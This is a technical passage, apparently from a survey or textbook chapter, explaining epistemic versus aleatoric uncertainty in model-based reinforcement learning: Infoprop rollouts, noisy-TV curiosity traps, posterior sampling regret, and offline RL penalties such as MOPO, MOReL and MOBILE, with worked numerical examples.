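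Limiting where the agent uses the model can lower the bound on how much the model overestimates the reward. This bound depends on the worst single-step error in the region used, and it grows with rollout length. If the worst error is $\epsilon$ and rollouts have no length limit, the bound is proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $100\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.9 and $10{,}000\epsilon$ for 0.99. Most methods therefore keep rollouts short. Infoprop instead uses the model only in a *trusted region*, where epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold, which allows longer rollouts.

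Inside that region, Infoprop treats the networks as several noisy instruments measuring one quantity and fuses their predictions. For a state with one dimension, let network $i$ of $M$ predict a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. The fused variance, the fused mean and the disagreement are

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{M}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

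The fused mean gives more weight to networks that predict less noise. If two networks predict means of 2 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the fused mean is 4, the fused variance is 1 and the disagreement is 4.

Infoprop then draws a sample $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen network, as TS1 does, but pulls it towards the fused mean. The next state comes from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \text{variance } (1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2, \qquad K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}.$$

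In the example, $K = 1/5$, so a sample of 7 gives a distribution with a mean of 4.6 and a variance of 0.8. The samples have a variance of 5, and shrinking them by a factor of 5 reduces this to $5/25 = 0.2$. Adding the remaining 0.8 gives a variance of 1, the same as the fused noise estimate, so the disagreement no longer adds to the simulated noise.

Going through a sample gives the same spread as drawing directly from the fused distribution, but it also shows how far the prediction can be trusted. If the networks agree, $K$ is 1 and the remaining variance is 0, so the sample determines the next state exactly. The more they disagree, the less the sample narrows down the next state. Frauenknecht and colleagues measure the information lost in each step by the entropy of the remaining distribution, and they stop a rollout when one step loses too much or the accumulated loss is too large.

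This entropy depends on the noise estimate as well as on disagreement, because the remaining variance can never exceed the fused noise estimate. With a noise variance of 1 and a disagreement of 0.04, the remaining variance is about 0.04, but with a noise variance of 0.01 and a disagreement of 4, it is about 0.01. The second prediction therefore counts as more trustworthy, even though its disagreement is a hundred times larger. The 2026 paper allows other measures for the trusted region, such as the average divergence between each network's prediction and the mixture of all of them, and these would not have the same limit.

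In the 2025 paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a Dyna-style agent with Infoprop on MuJoCo tasks, using five random seeds for each. It did at least as well as MACURA, the group's previous method, and substantially better than MBPO, a standard method with a preset rollout length. On a one-legged hopper, Infoprop's rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the real distribution, while MBPO used 11 steps and MACURA at most 10. Infoprop's rollouts were longer than those of the earlier methods on every task in the main comparison except the four-legged "ant".

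Better simulated data did not always produce a better agent. Training became unstable on the humanoid. On the hopper, the strictest threshold produced the most accurate rollouts but made learning unstable, while a threshold looser than the standard one gave steadier results. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability to overfitting in the part of the agent that estimates values. When they added layer normalisation, a common way of stabilising networks, learning was steady even with the strictest threshold.

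### The Mini Wheelbot trial

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, tried the same agent on a physical robot, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle that has to balance while it drives. Its motors don't turn it directly, so it steers through gyroscopic effects and the geometry of its wheels. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) describes the robot as unstable and its steering as beyond classic linear control methods.

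The task was to drive round a fixed track as fast as possible. The agent received an estimate of the robot's physical state and the positions of the next 30 points on the track, and set the motor torques directly. Its reward increased with speed, decreased with distance from the centre line, and included a penalty for crashing or leaving the track. The agent had no hand-built simulator. Its dynamics model had to learn only the robot's motion, because the track was already known.

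A person first collected one minute of training data by steering the robot with a joystick through an approximate model-predictive controller, which kept it balanced. The robot then drove under its current policy and sent the recorded data to a computing cluster, which retrained the model and policy. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11.

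| | Joystick and predictive controller | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The agent also completed more than three times as many laps. It learned to take fast corners with a controlled slip, which is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator.

The trial compared the policy with the same joystick-driven system that had supplied the starting data, not with a controller built for racing. According to Subhasish and colleagues, nobody had designed a controller for this task before. Frauenknecht and colleagues summarise the result as a policy that substantially outperforms a model-predictive control baseline, which makes the baseline sound stronger than it was.

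The paper describes one training run, with no comparison run on the same robot that used ordinary TS1 rollouts or left out the stopping rules. The trial therefore shows that an agent with Infoprop can learn a difficult physical task from very little real data, but not how much of that success came from handling uncertainty well rather than from the large amount of simulation, the good starting data or the frequent retraining. The 11 minutes count only the robot's time, not the computing time on the cluster.

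### Is the ensemble unbiased where the agent trusts it?

Infoprop relies on two assumptions about the trusted region: the predicted variance is at least as large as the true noise, and the networks are not wrong in the same direction. Jiménez and colleagues give good reason to doubt the second, since the networks in their simulation shared errors even where they had training data. They attribute this bias to regularisation, which keeps networks from overfitting, and show that the bias can arise even when the networks are flexible enough to represent the truth.

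In the earlier example of a shared error, every network was wrong by 1 in the same direction and learned a variance of 1.01 instead of 0.01. Suppose that dynamics models make this error in the change in position at every step. The networks agree, so $K$ is 1, the remaining variance is 0 and Infoprop records no loss of information. After ten steps the rollout is off by 10 on average, and neither stopping rule has ended it. The variance of the simulated noise is also about a hundred times too large, so the rollouts again look too random, but this time fusing the predictions can't fix it. The first assumption still holds, since the predicted variance is larger than the true noise variance.

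The evidence for the assumptions is thin by comparison. Frauenknecht and colleagues cite the random walk, where the Infoprop rollouts were slightly more random than the real ones and showed no substantial bias. But the next position there is just the sum of the current position and the action, which is very easy to learn. They also report similar behaviour on the MuJoCo tasks, and the close match on the hopper is some evidence for the assumptions. However, that match covers states the agent visited in one simulator, and the paper shows it for only a few dimensions of the state.

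The thresholds don't test for bias either. After each round of training, the agent computes the entropy for every recorded transition and sets the single-step threshold at the 99th percentile. In each dimension of the state, 99% of these transitions therefore pass, however wrong the predictions are. A better check would compare the fused mean with real transitions that the networks had not trained on. If the average error over similar transitions is clearly different from zero, the networks share a bias.

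*Can we trust our models?* (2026) partly defends such methods. It accepts that the spread of a calibrated second-order distribution can't include bias, but argues that users can still trust the model in regions where it is calibrated. This argument concerns classification. Applying it to Infoprop would also require evidence that the model is calibrated in the trusted region, which a percentile of the ensemble's own entropies does not provide.

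Disagreement can also fail to signal error in models that learn from camera images. These models usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, a *latent state*, and predict how that state changes. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four simulated tasks and used five extra networks to measure disagreement. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the model tended to pull it back towards familiar latent states. Disagreement then fell while the predicted motion moved further from the true motion, and the model could predict rewards that were too high. A disagreement threshold would not stop such rollouts. In an ensemble that worked on physical states, such as joint angles and speeds, uncertainty rose along with the error. Berger and colleagues caution that their pictures of the pull towards familiar states are qualitative.

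The Wheelbot avoided this problem because it used estimates of its physical state, but its model could still have been biased, especially about slipping. An agent can still learn with a biased model. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can take a corner fast, the agent tries it, the robot leaves the track, and the next round of training includes the failure. But this correction requires the robot to fail first. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), which builds a safety filter on Infoprop, therefore states that safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the trusted region.

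## Exploration experiments: posterior sampling and the search for disagreement

An agent that gathers its own training data can seek out states where its epistemic uncertainty is high, because visiting them improves its model. In the earlier example, the corridor robot roughly halved its expected slips by trying the corridor it knew least about. More visits don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart may spend its time wherever outcomes are most random.

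### The noisy television

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that acts at random may never reach it. A common remedy is to add an *intrinsic reward* for behaviour that should improve the agent's knowledge. One version, called *curiosity*, rewards the agent for prediction error, measured as the squared difference between its predicted next observation and the actual one. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments. With one way of encoding the screen, the curious agent collected more points than a random one in 75% of the Atari games.

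Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal in long runs. Even a perfect dynamics model can't predict a random picture, so the curiosity reward for changing channels never runs out. Burda and colleagues note that the same can happen in a predictable environment if the model is too simple or the agent can't observe everything relevant.

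A small example shows why ensemble disagreement avoids the problem. Suppose the television displays an unknown average plus fresh noise with variance 1, and the agent's prior for the average also has variance 1. This is the one-weight problem again, so after $n$ viewings an ensemble that matches the posterior has variance $1/(n+1)$. The expected squared prediction error is $1 + 1/(n+1)$ because the next number includes new noise. A quiet room nearby displays a fixed number, for which the agent has the same prior.

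| Earlier visits | Television: error | Television: disagreement | Quiet room: error | Quiet room: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from its hundredth look at the television than from its first visit to the quiet room, so it has no reason to leave. An agent rewarded for disagreement prefers the quiet room after watching the television once. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the first agent's failure as a mismatch between prediction error and the value of information, since watching the television adds no valuable information.

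Another approach is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error. In the example, the expected error falls by 0.5 after the first viewing of the television and by only 0.0001 after the hundredth, so the reward shrinks toward zero with no need for an ensemble. Progress is hard to measure, however, because a single squared error on well-learned static has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the agent must average many errors to detect that progress has stopped. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method of this kind and also distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on itself.

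*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how bad the trap can be. Half the cells of a 30 × 30 grid display a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels on every visit, and the other half are predictable. The best possible prediction for a random cell is one half for every pixel, which gives an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. After 35,000 steps with a curiosity reward from 1991, the model's error on the *predictable* cells averaged 7.11 over five seeds, no better than the best possible error on the random cells.

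### Subtracting the noise

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) keeps prediction error as the reward but subtracts an estimate of the noise. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each part of the next observation, using nearly the same loss as Kendall and Gal. The intrinsic reward is the squared error minus $\eta$ times the predicted variance. With $\eta = 1$ and a correct noise estimate, the average reward from the television in the example is $1 + 1/(n+1) - 1 = 1/(n+1)$, which equals the disagreement of the ideal ensemble.

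They tested the new method in grid worlds of four and six rooms, using five seeds. Some runs included a "television", an action that did nothing except replace about half of the next observation with random values. Without the television, agents using the new method and agents using ordinary curiosity visited similar numbers of states, and both beat an agent with no intrinsic reward. With the television, the agents using ordinary curiosity visited far fewer states, while those using the new method were almost unaffected.

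In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next frame with a photograph from CIFAR-10. This also trapped two methods that did better than the new one when there were no photographs. The first predicts only features that help identify the agent's last action, which should filter out irrelevant noise. However, a photograph that appears when the agent takes the extra action helps identify that action, so the features can include it. The second, random network distillation, rewards the error in predicting a fixed random network's output for the current observation. That output contains no noise, but a large supply of new photographs keeps the error high.

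The two games are weaker evidence for separating the kinds of uncertainty than they appear, because Mavor-Parker and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2 in them and allowed negative rewards. Once the agent has learned the noise, it earns about $1 - 2 = -1$ each time it watches the television, and 0 for a predictable state it has learned. This penalty discourages watching static more strongly than a reward of 0 would. The researchers also acknowledge that the noise estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar states, where accurate estimates matter most for exploration. If the squared error in a new room is 1 but the network predicts a variance of 3, then with $\eta = 1$ the agent earns −2 there and learns to avoid the room.

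They found a natural trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze, the banks reappear in random places, and the dynamite it drops explodes at unpredictable times. A curious agent learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite. It covered less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. With the noise subtracted, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse. Game scores, which Burda and colleagues had used to judge curious agents, can therefore be a misleading measure of exploration.

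### Posterior sampling

Removing the noise still leaves an agent that wants to visit everything it can't yet predict, whether or not this helps with its task. *Posterior sampling* explores only where a plausible model predicts a benefit. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent should keep a full posterior distribution over models of its environment. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, credit him with the following algorithm, which they analysed:

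1. Choose a prior distribution over models.
2. At the start of an episode, draw one model from the current posterior.
3. Compute the best policy for that model.
4. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
5. Update the posterior with everything observed, and return to step 2.

Suppose a robot starts each ten-step episode in the middle of a row of rooms, ten steps from either end. It knows the layout and the reward at the left end, which is 0.1. The reward at the right end is either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and the robot can find out which only by going there.

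A robot that chooses each step at random reaches the right end only if it chooses "right" ten times in a row, which happens in one episode out of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the ends were 20 steps away, it would happen in about one episode in a million. The common *epsilon-greedy* rule, which takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise, does even worse here. If the robot treats the unvisited end as worth 0, it heads left, and with 10% random actions it goes right on only 5% of steps. The chance of ten in a row is then about one in ten trillion.

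With posterior sampling, the sampled model has a reward at the right end in half of the episodes. The best policy for that model goes straight there, so the robot needs two episodes on average to learn whether the reward exists, however long the row is.

The robot has to keep the sampled model for the whole episode. If it draws a new model at every step, half of the draws will have no reward on the right and will send it left. It then reaches the right end only if ten draws in a row include a reward there, which again has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The robot does no better than if it tossed a coin at every step, even though each step is sensible under some plausible model.

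### The regret bound

*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. For an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $\tau$ steps, Osband and colleagues prove that the expected regret of posterior sampling after $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] = O\!\left(\tau S \sqrt{A T \log(SAT)}\right).$$

Ignoring the logarithm, training four times as long only doubles the bound, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The bound contains no term like $2^\tau$.

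The proof starts from the fact that, given everything the agent has observed, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution. The best possible reward in the true model therefore equals, on average, the reward that the chosen policy would get in the sampled model. So the expected regret of an episode equals the expected difference between the policy's rewards in the sampled and true models.

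In the first episode in the row of rooms, the robot loses 0.9 if the reward at the right end is 1 but the sampled model predicts 0, and it loses 0.1 in the opposite case. Each case has a probability of 1/4, so the expected regret is 0.25. The sampled model predicts more reward than the robot receives only when the robot goes right and finds nothing. The gap is then 1, and this happens with probability 1/4, so the expected gap is also 0.25. An over-optimistic sample therefore leads the robot to the place where it can correct the error. The rest of the proof shows how fast such errors shrink as visits accumulate.

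The theorem assumes that the true environment was drawn from the prior, that states and actions are finite and known, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent samples exactly from the posterior and computes the best policy for each sampled environment. The expectation averages over environments drawn from the prior. Osband and colleagues extend the long-run result to any single environment with non-zero prior probability. If there is a reward at the right end but the prior rules it out, the robot always goes left and loses 0.9 per episode.

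The bound describes how regret grows but predicts its size poorly. Without its constant and logarithm, the bound is $100\sqrt{2T}$ for ten states, two actions and ten-step episodes. No agent can lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds 20,000 steps. In the row of rooms, the total expected regret is only 0.5. If the reward at the right end is 1, the robot wastes one episode on average and loses 0.9, and if the reward is 0, the single visit adds 0.1 to the regret.

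### An ensemble in place of the posterior

An agent that learns from screen images can't compute an exact posterior over models, or the best policy for each sample. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) replaces the posterior with an ensemble. DQN, or deep Q-network, learns the value of each action with a neural network. The bootstrapped version has several output layers, or "heads", which share the lower layers but estimate the values separately. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it to the end. Because the agent samples values directly, it doesn't have to plan in a sampled dynamics model.

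They tested this on chains of $N$ states with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end. They counted a chain as solved once an algorithm had earned the best possible reward in 100 episodes. Any method that explores without planning ahead needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to solve a chain, which is 611 for 20 states and about 524,000 for 30. Each algorithm ran for 2,000 episodes with three seeds. Only bootstrapped DQN still performed well as the chains became longer. The version that picked a new head at every step did not, nor did the one that combined the heads into a single policy.

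With ten heads, bootstrapped DQN reached human performance on 49 Atari games 30% faster than DQN on average, although its peak performance was similar. All ten heads trained on the same data, so this version had no bootstrap in the statistical sense. Osband and colleagues had found that resampling the data made little difference, which they called strange. The heads differed because each started from its own random weights and learned from its own estimates of later values.

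According to the 2016 paper, the method should work if the heads' estimates are at least as spread out as the correct posterior, but random starting weights will not always be enough. Osband later helped develop randomised prior functions to address this problem.

### Disagreement as a reward

Plan2Explore (2020) uses ensemble disagreement as the reward. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it directs the agent to states where its model is most uncertain and produces a model that the agent can quickly adapt to new tasks. This suits an agent that does not yet know its task, but it can waste time when the task is known. For example, suppose the reward at the right end of the row could be at most 0.05, while the left end gives 0.1. An agent using posterior sampling would never go to the right end, but one that seeks disagreement still would.

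The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty matters most when the noise varies between states. Suppose one state has a noise variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 0.1, while a second has a noise variance of 0.5 and an epistemic variance of 1. The totals are 4.1 and 1.5, so an agent that seeks total variance goes to the first state, where it has little to learn. If both had a noise variance of 4, the totals would be 4.1 and 5, and the agent would correctly choose the second. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that total uncertainty is a usable guide only when the noise is the same everywhere.

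Depeweg and colleagues had already shown the practical effect in their active-learning tests, where choosing data by mutual information beat choosing by total entropy on the two problems with uneven noise. For normal distributions, the mutual information between an observation and the unknown mean is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{epistemic variance}}{\text{aleatoric variance}}\right).$$

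This gives 0.02 bits for the noisy state in the example and 0.79 bits for the other. The noise appears in the formula because a noisy observation gives less information about the mean. A reward based only on the variance of the ensemble's mean predictions does not account for the noise. If two networks' means are 2 apart, that variance is 1 regardless of how noisy the state is.

Kim and colleagues use a reward that does account for the noise, the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*. It has the same form as the mutual information score but uses a different kind of entropy. This entropy has an exact formula for mixtures of normal distributions, and a robot can compute it fast enough to use while planning. For the two networks with means 2 apart, the reward is 0.38 if each predicts a noise variance of 1, and 0.005 if each predicts 100. The robot adds this reward to its ordinary objective, so it explores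 mainly near behaviour useful for its task.

Some recent methods still mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several predictions from one stochastic model, treats them as an ensemble, and uses their variance as the exploration bonus. If the model had perfectly learned to predict a television showing static, its samples would vary as much as the static, so the bonus would never fall and the agent would keep watching.

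### Tests of uncertainty-driven agents

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, added four uncertainty estimators to DQN: Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, a Gaussian process on learned features, and PostNet, a type of evidential network that also estimates the density of its training data. The simulated tasks were balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft, with five seeds each.

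With each of the three methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty, the agent was tested with two ways of choosing actions. It drew a value for each action from either the epistemic distribution or the predicted noise, then took the action with the highest value. With all three methods, the agent learned significantly faster when it sampled from the epistemic distribution. But under epsilon-greedy exploration, only PostNet's epistemic estimate fell during training. The other estimates rose or did not settle.

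An agent can therefore learn well with an epistemic estimate that doesn't shrink as it should. The comparison also favours epistemic sampling, since adding predicted noise to the values would probably disrupt almost any agent. Charpentier and colleagues disturbed the states, actions and dynamics only after training, so their tests don't show whether the agents would have avoided a noisy television while learning.

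*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on ten manipulation tasks with simulated robot arms, without giving them the reward. A simulated judge picked the better of two short recordings, and the agent learned a reward model from these choices. The agent's planner added bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value function. The agent also asked the judge about pairs of recordings that looked both promising and uncertain, a strategy called optimistic querying. The table gives the success rate averaged over a million training steps and all ten tasks.

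| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5 |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3 |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8 |
| Without optimistic querying | 69.3 |
| Without any of these | 62.6 |

Two methods without a dynamics model scored 60.8% and 61.6%. The gain from uncertainty was largest on harder tasks, such as sweeping an object into a hole, where success rose from 1.1% to 36.4%. The three bonuses without optimistic querying gave about half of the overall gain, from 62.6% to 69.3%.

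These results support exploration bonuses but provide little evidence about separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Nabail and colleagues used the Jensen–Rényi divergence only for the reward model, and removing that bonus lowered performance by only 0.6 points. For the dynamics and value functions they used plain disagreement, which they describe as including both kinds. The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain, because the ablations used five seeds and the standard errors on the harder tasks were often above ten points.

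### When the ensemble has the wrong spread

Nabail and colleagues also prove a regret bound, but it assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes and a planner that always finds the best plan, while their experiments use ensembles of neural networks, a gap they acknowledge. The bound for $N$ episodes is proportional to $\sqrt{N}\,\Gamma^{3/2}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and rewards. It guarantees that the average regret per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/3}$. How fast $\Gamma$ grows depends on how smooth the true dynamics and reward functions are.

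Measurements on learned dynamics models suggest the gap is large. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles that predict a robot's motion. The true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time. At 100 steps ahead, it did so only 15% of the time for an independently trained ensemble, which was overconfident by a factor of 5.2. A released ensemble whose members shared most of their layers was about twice as overconfident. Bootstrapped DQN similarly shares layers to save computation, which makes its heads less varied.

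An error of this size could stop posterior sampling from exploring. Suppose the left end of the row gives a reward of 1, and the robot's correct belief about the reward at the right end is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sampled reward on the right is above 1 in about 16% of episodes, so the robot goes there within six or seven episodes on average. If its standard deviation is 5.2 times too small, this takes about ten million episodes. The same error doesn't affect a robot rewarded only for disagreement, because dividing every reward by 5.2 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the disagreement must still be highest in the right places.

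*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that. In a family of models that predict image features, trained with five seeds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the true prediction error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. An exploring agent tries actions unlike those in its data, so it may depend on disagreement where disagreement is uninformative. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking.

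*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that such failures can come from the training procedure. If training leads every network to the same predictor, ensemble disagreement goes to zero as training continues, even when the data leave real epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble whose disagreement falls in front of the television has therefore not necessarily learned what can be known about it. In a linear model, the weights in directions that the data leave undetermined keep their random starting values. Starting values with a standard deviation of 0.1 then give an epistemic variance 100 times smaller than a prior with a standard deviation of 1 would. How much the agent explores then depends on the scale of the starting values, which most users choose for other reasons.

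## Learning from fixed data: what happens when the model is made perfect

An agent that explores can correct its dynamics model by acting and seeing what happens. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent must learn a policy only from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, such as logs of human driving. This suits tasks in which trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. But if the model's predictions make an action missing from the data look better than it is, the agent can't discover the mistake by trying the action during training, so model exploitation is a greater threat here than in the earlier experiments.

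Most model-based methods for this setting use the same procedure, which they take from MBPO:

1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the recorded data.
2. Pick a recorded state and simulate a short rollout from it under the current policy, often of only one to five steps.
3. Train the policy and its value function on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps, then return to step 2.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested this procedure without safeguards on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On the simulated hopper, with data from an agent's whole training history, the procedure scored 49.8, while Soft Actor-Critic, which has no dynamics model, scored 1.9. On the half-cheetah, with data partly from an expert, the procedure scored 9.7, below the 35.8 from copying the recorded actions.

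### A penalty on the reward

Yu and colleagues' remedy starts from a bound. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in the real system, and let $u(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one. Then

$$\eta(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \gamma c,$$

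where the expectation is over rollouts in the model. The constant $c$ converts an error in the predicted distribution into an error in value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no state is worth more than 100, so $c = 100$ and $\lambda = 99$. If the model's distribution differs from the true one by a total variation of 0.01, the penalty is 0.99, almost the whole of the largest possible reward.

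A policy that maximises the penalised return earns at least that much in reality. Yu and colleagues also prove that its real return is at least any other policy's real return minus twice that other policy's total expected penalty. The agent can therefore move beyond the recorded data when the expected gain is worth the risk.

The proof needs a valid $u$, which nobody has for a neural network. The practical algorithm replaces it with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts:

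$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F .$$

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose $\lambda$ by experiment.

### A rule that halts the rollout

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold instead. They divide all combinations of state and action into "known" and "unknown". An unknown combination sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. The practical test for "unknown" is the largest distance between any two networks' mean predictions:

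$$\max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|_2 > \text{threshold}.$$

The theory behind the rule assumes that the model's total variation from the truth is at most $\alpha$ wherever the detector reports "known". Leaving aside errors about the starting state, a policy's value in the pessimistic model then exceeds its real value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

For rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values lie between −100 and 100. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 allows an overestimate of 19.8, while an $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows 198, nearly the whole range. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model is very accurate. The threshold on disagreement doesn't establish what $\alpha$ is.

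Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has an advantage over halting because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. On D4RL, however, Kidambi and colleagues reported an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Which uncertainty each method penalises

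The two formulas can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that two networks predict a robot's next position:

| Predicted means | Predicted standard deviations | MOPO's penalty, before multiplying by λ | MOReL's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

MOReL uses disagreement between means, the usual epistemic estimate. MOPO's penalty uses only the nominally aleatoric output, not the means. Yu and colleagues wanted it to capture both kinds of uncertainty, but later descriptions differ. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) labels the penalty "max aleatory", which fits the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-type penalties as epistemic uncertainty from ensemble disagreement, and Nabail and colleagues also call MOPO's penalty epistemic.

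MOPO's penalty can still measure model error in practice. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the MuJoCo robot tasks are deterministic, so the predicted variance probably reflects the networks' errors, as in PETS. In a noisy task, the same penalty would also discourage actions with random outcomes, even if the model predicted the distribution of those outcomes perfectly.

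Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several penalties with the true error of the dynamics model. In a rollout on a hopper dataset, the ensemble's variance followed the true error most closely. They also found that much longer rollouts with larger penalties typically improved performance. Successful penalties could be low for inputs far from the recorded data, which also suggests that estimating model error is different from detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

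### Replacing the learned model with the true one

If these penalties help because they protect the agent from model errors, an agent with a perfect model should do at least as well without them. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. All the uncertainty penalties are then zero, so methods that differ only in their penalties become the same algorithm.

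The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes ensemble disagreement, and RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "mixed" data from an agent's training history, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained agent and an expert.

| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
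|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
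| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

When the true dynamics replaced its learned model, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets. Model errors can't explain these drops, because the true dynamics have none. On the three half-cheetah datasets, the score barely changed on two and fell moderately on the third, so the abstract's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too broad.

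### How a value can grow without any reward

With perfect dynamics, the procedure differs from ordinary reinforcement learning mainly in its short rollouts, which always start from recorded states. The trouble comes from the way the agent learns values. After a step from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes its estimate for the first state using its estimate for the second:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

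Suppose a robot moves along a line, at most one unit per step. The recorded data cover positions 0 to 10, and each rollout starts in that range and lasts five steps. The robot can reach position 15 only by starting at 10 and moving a full unit right at every step, so it arrives on the last step, when the rollout ends.

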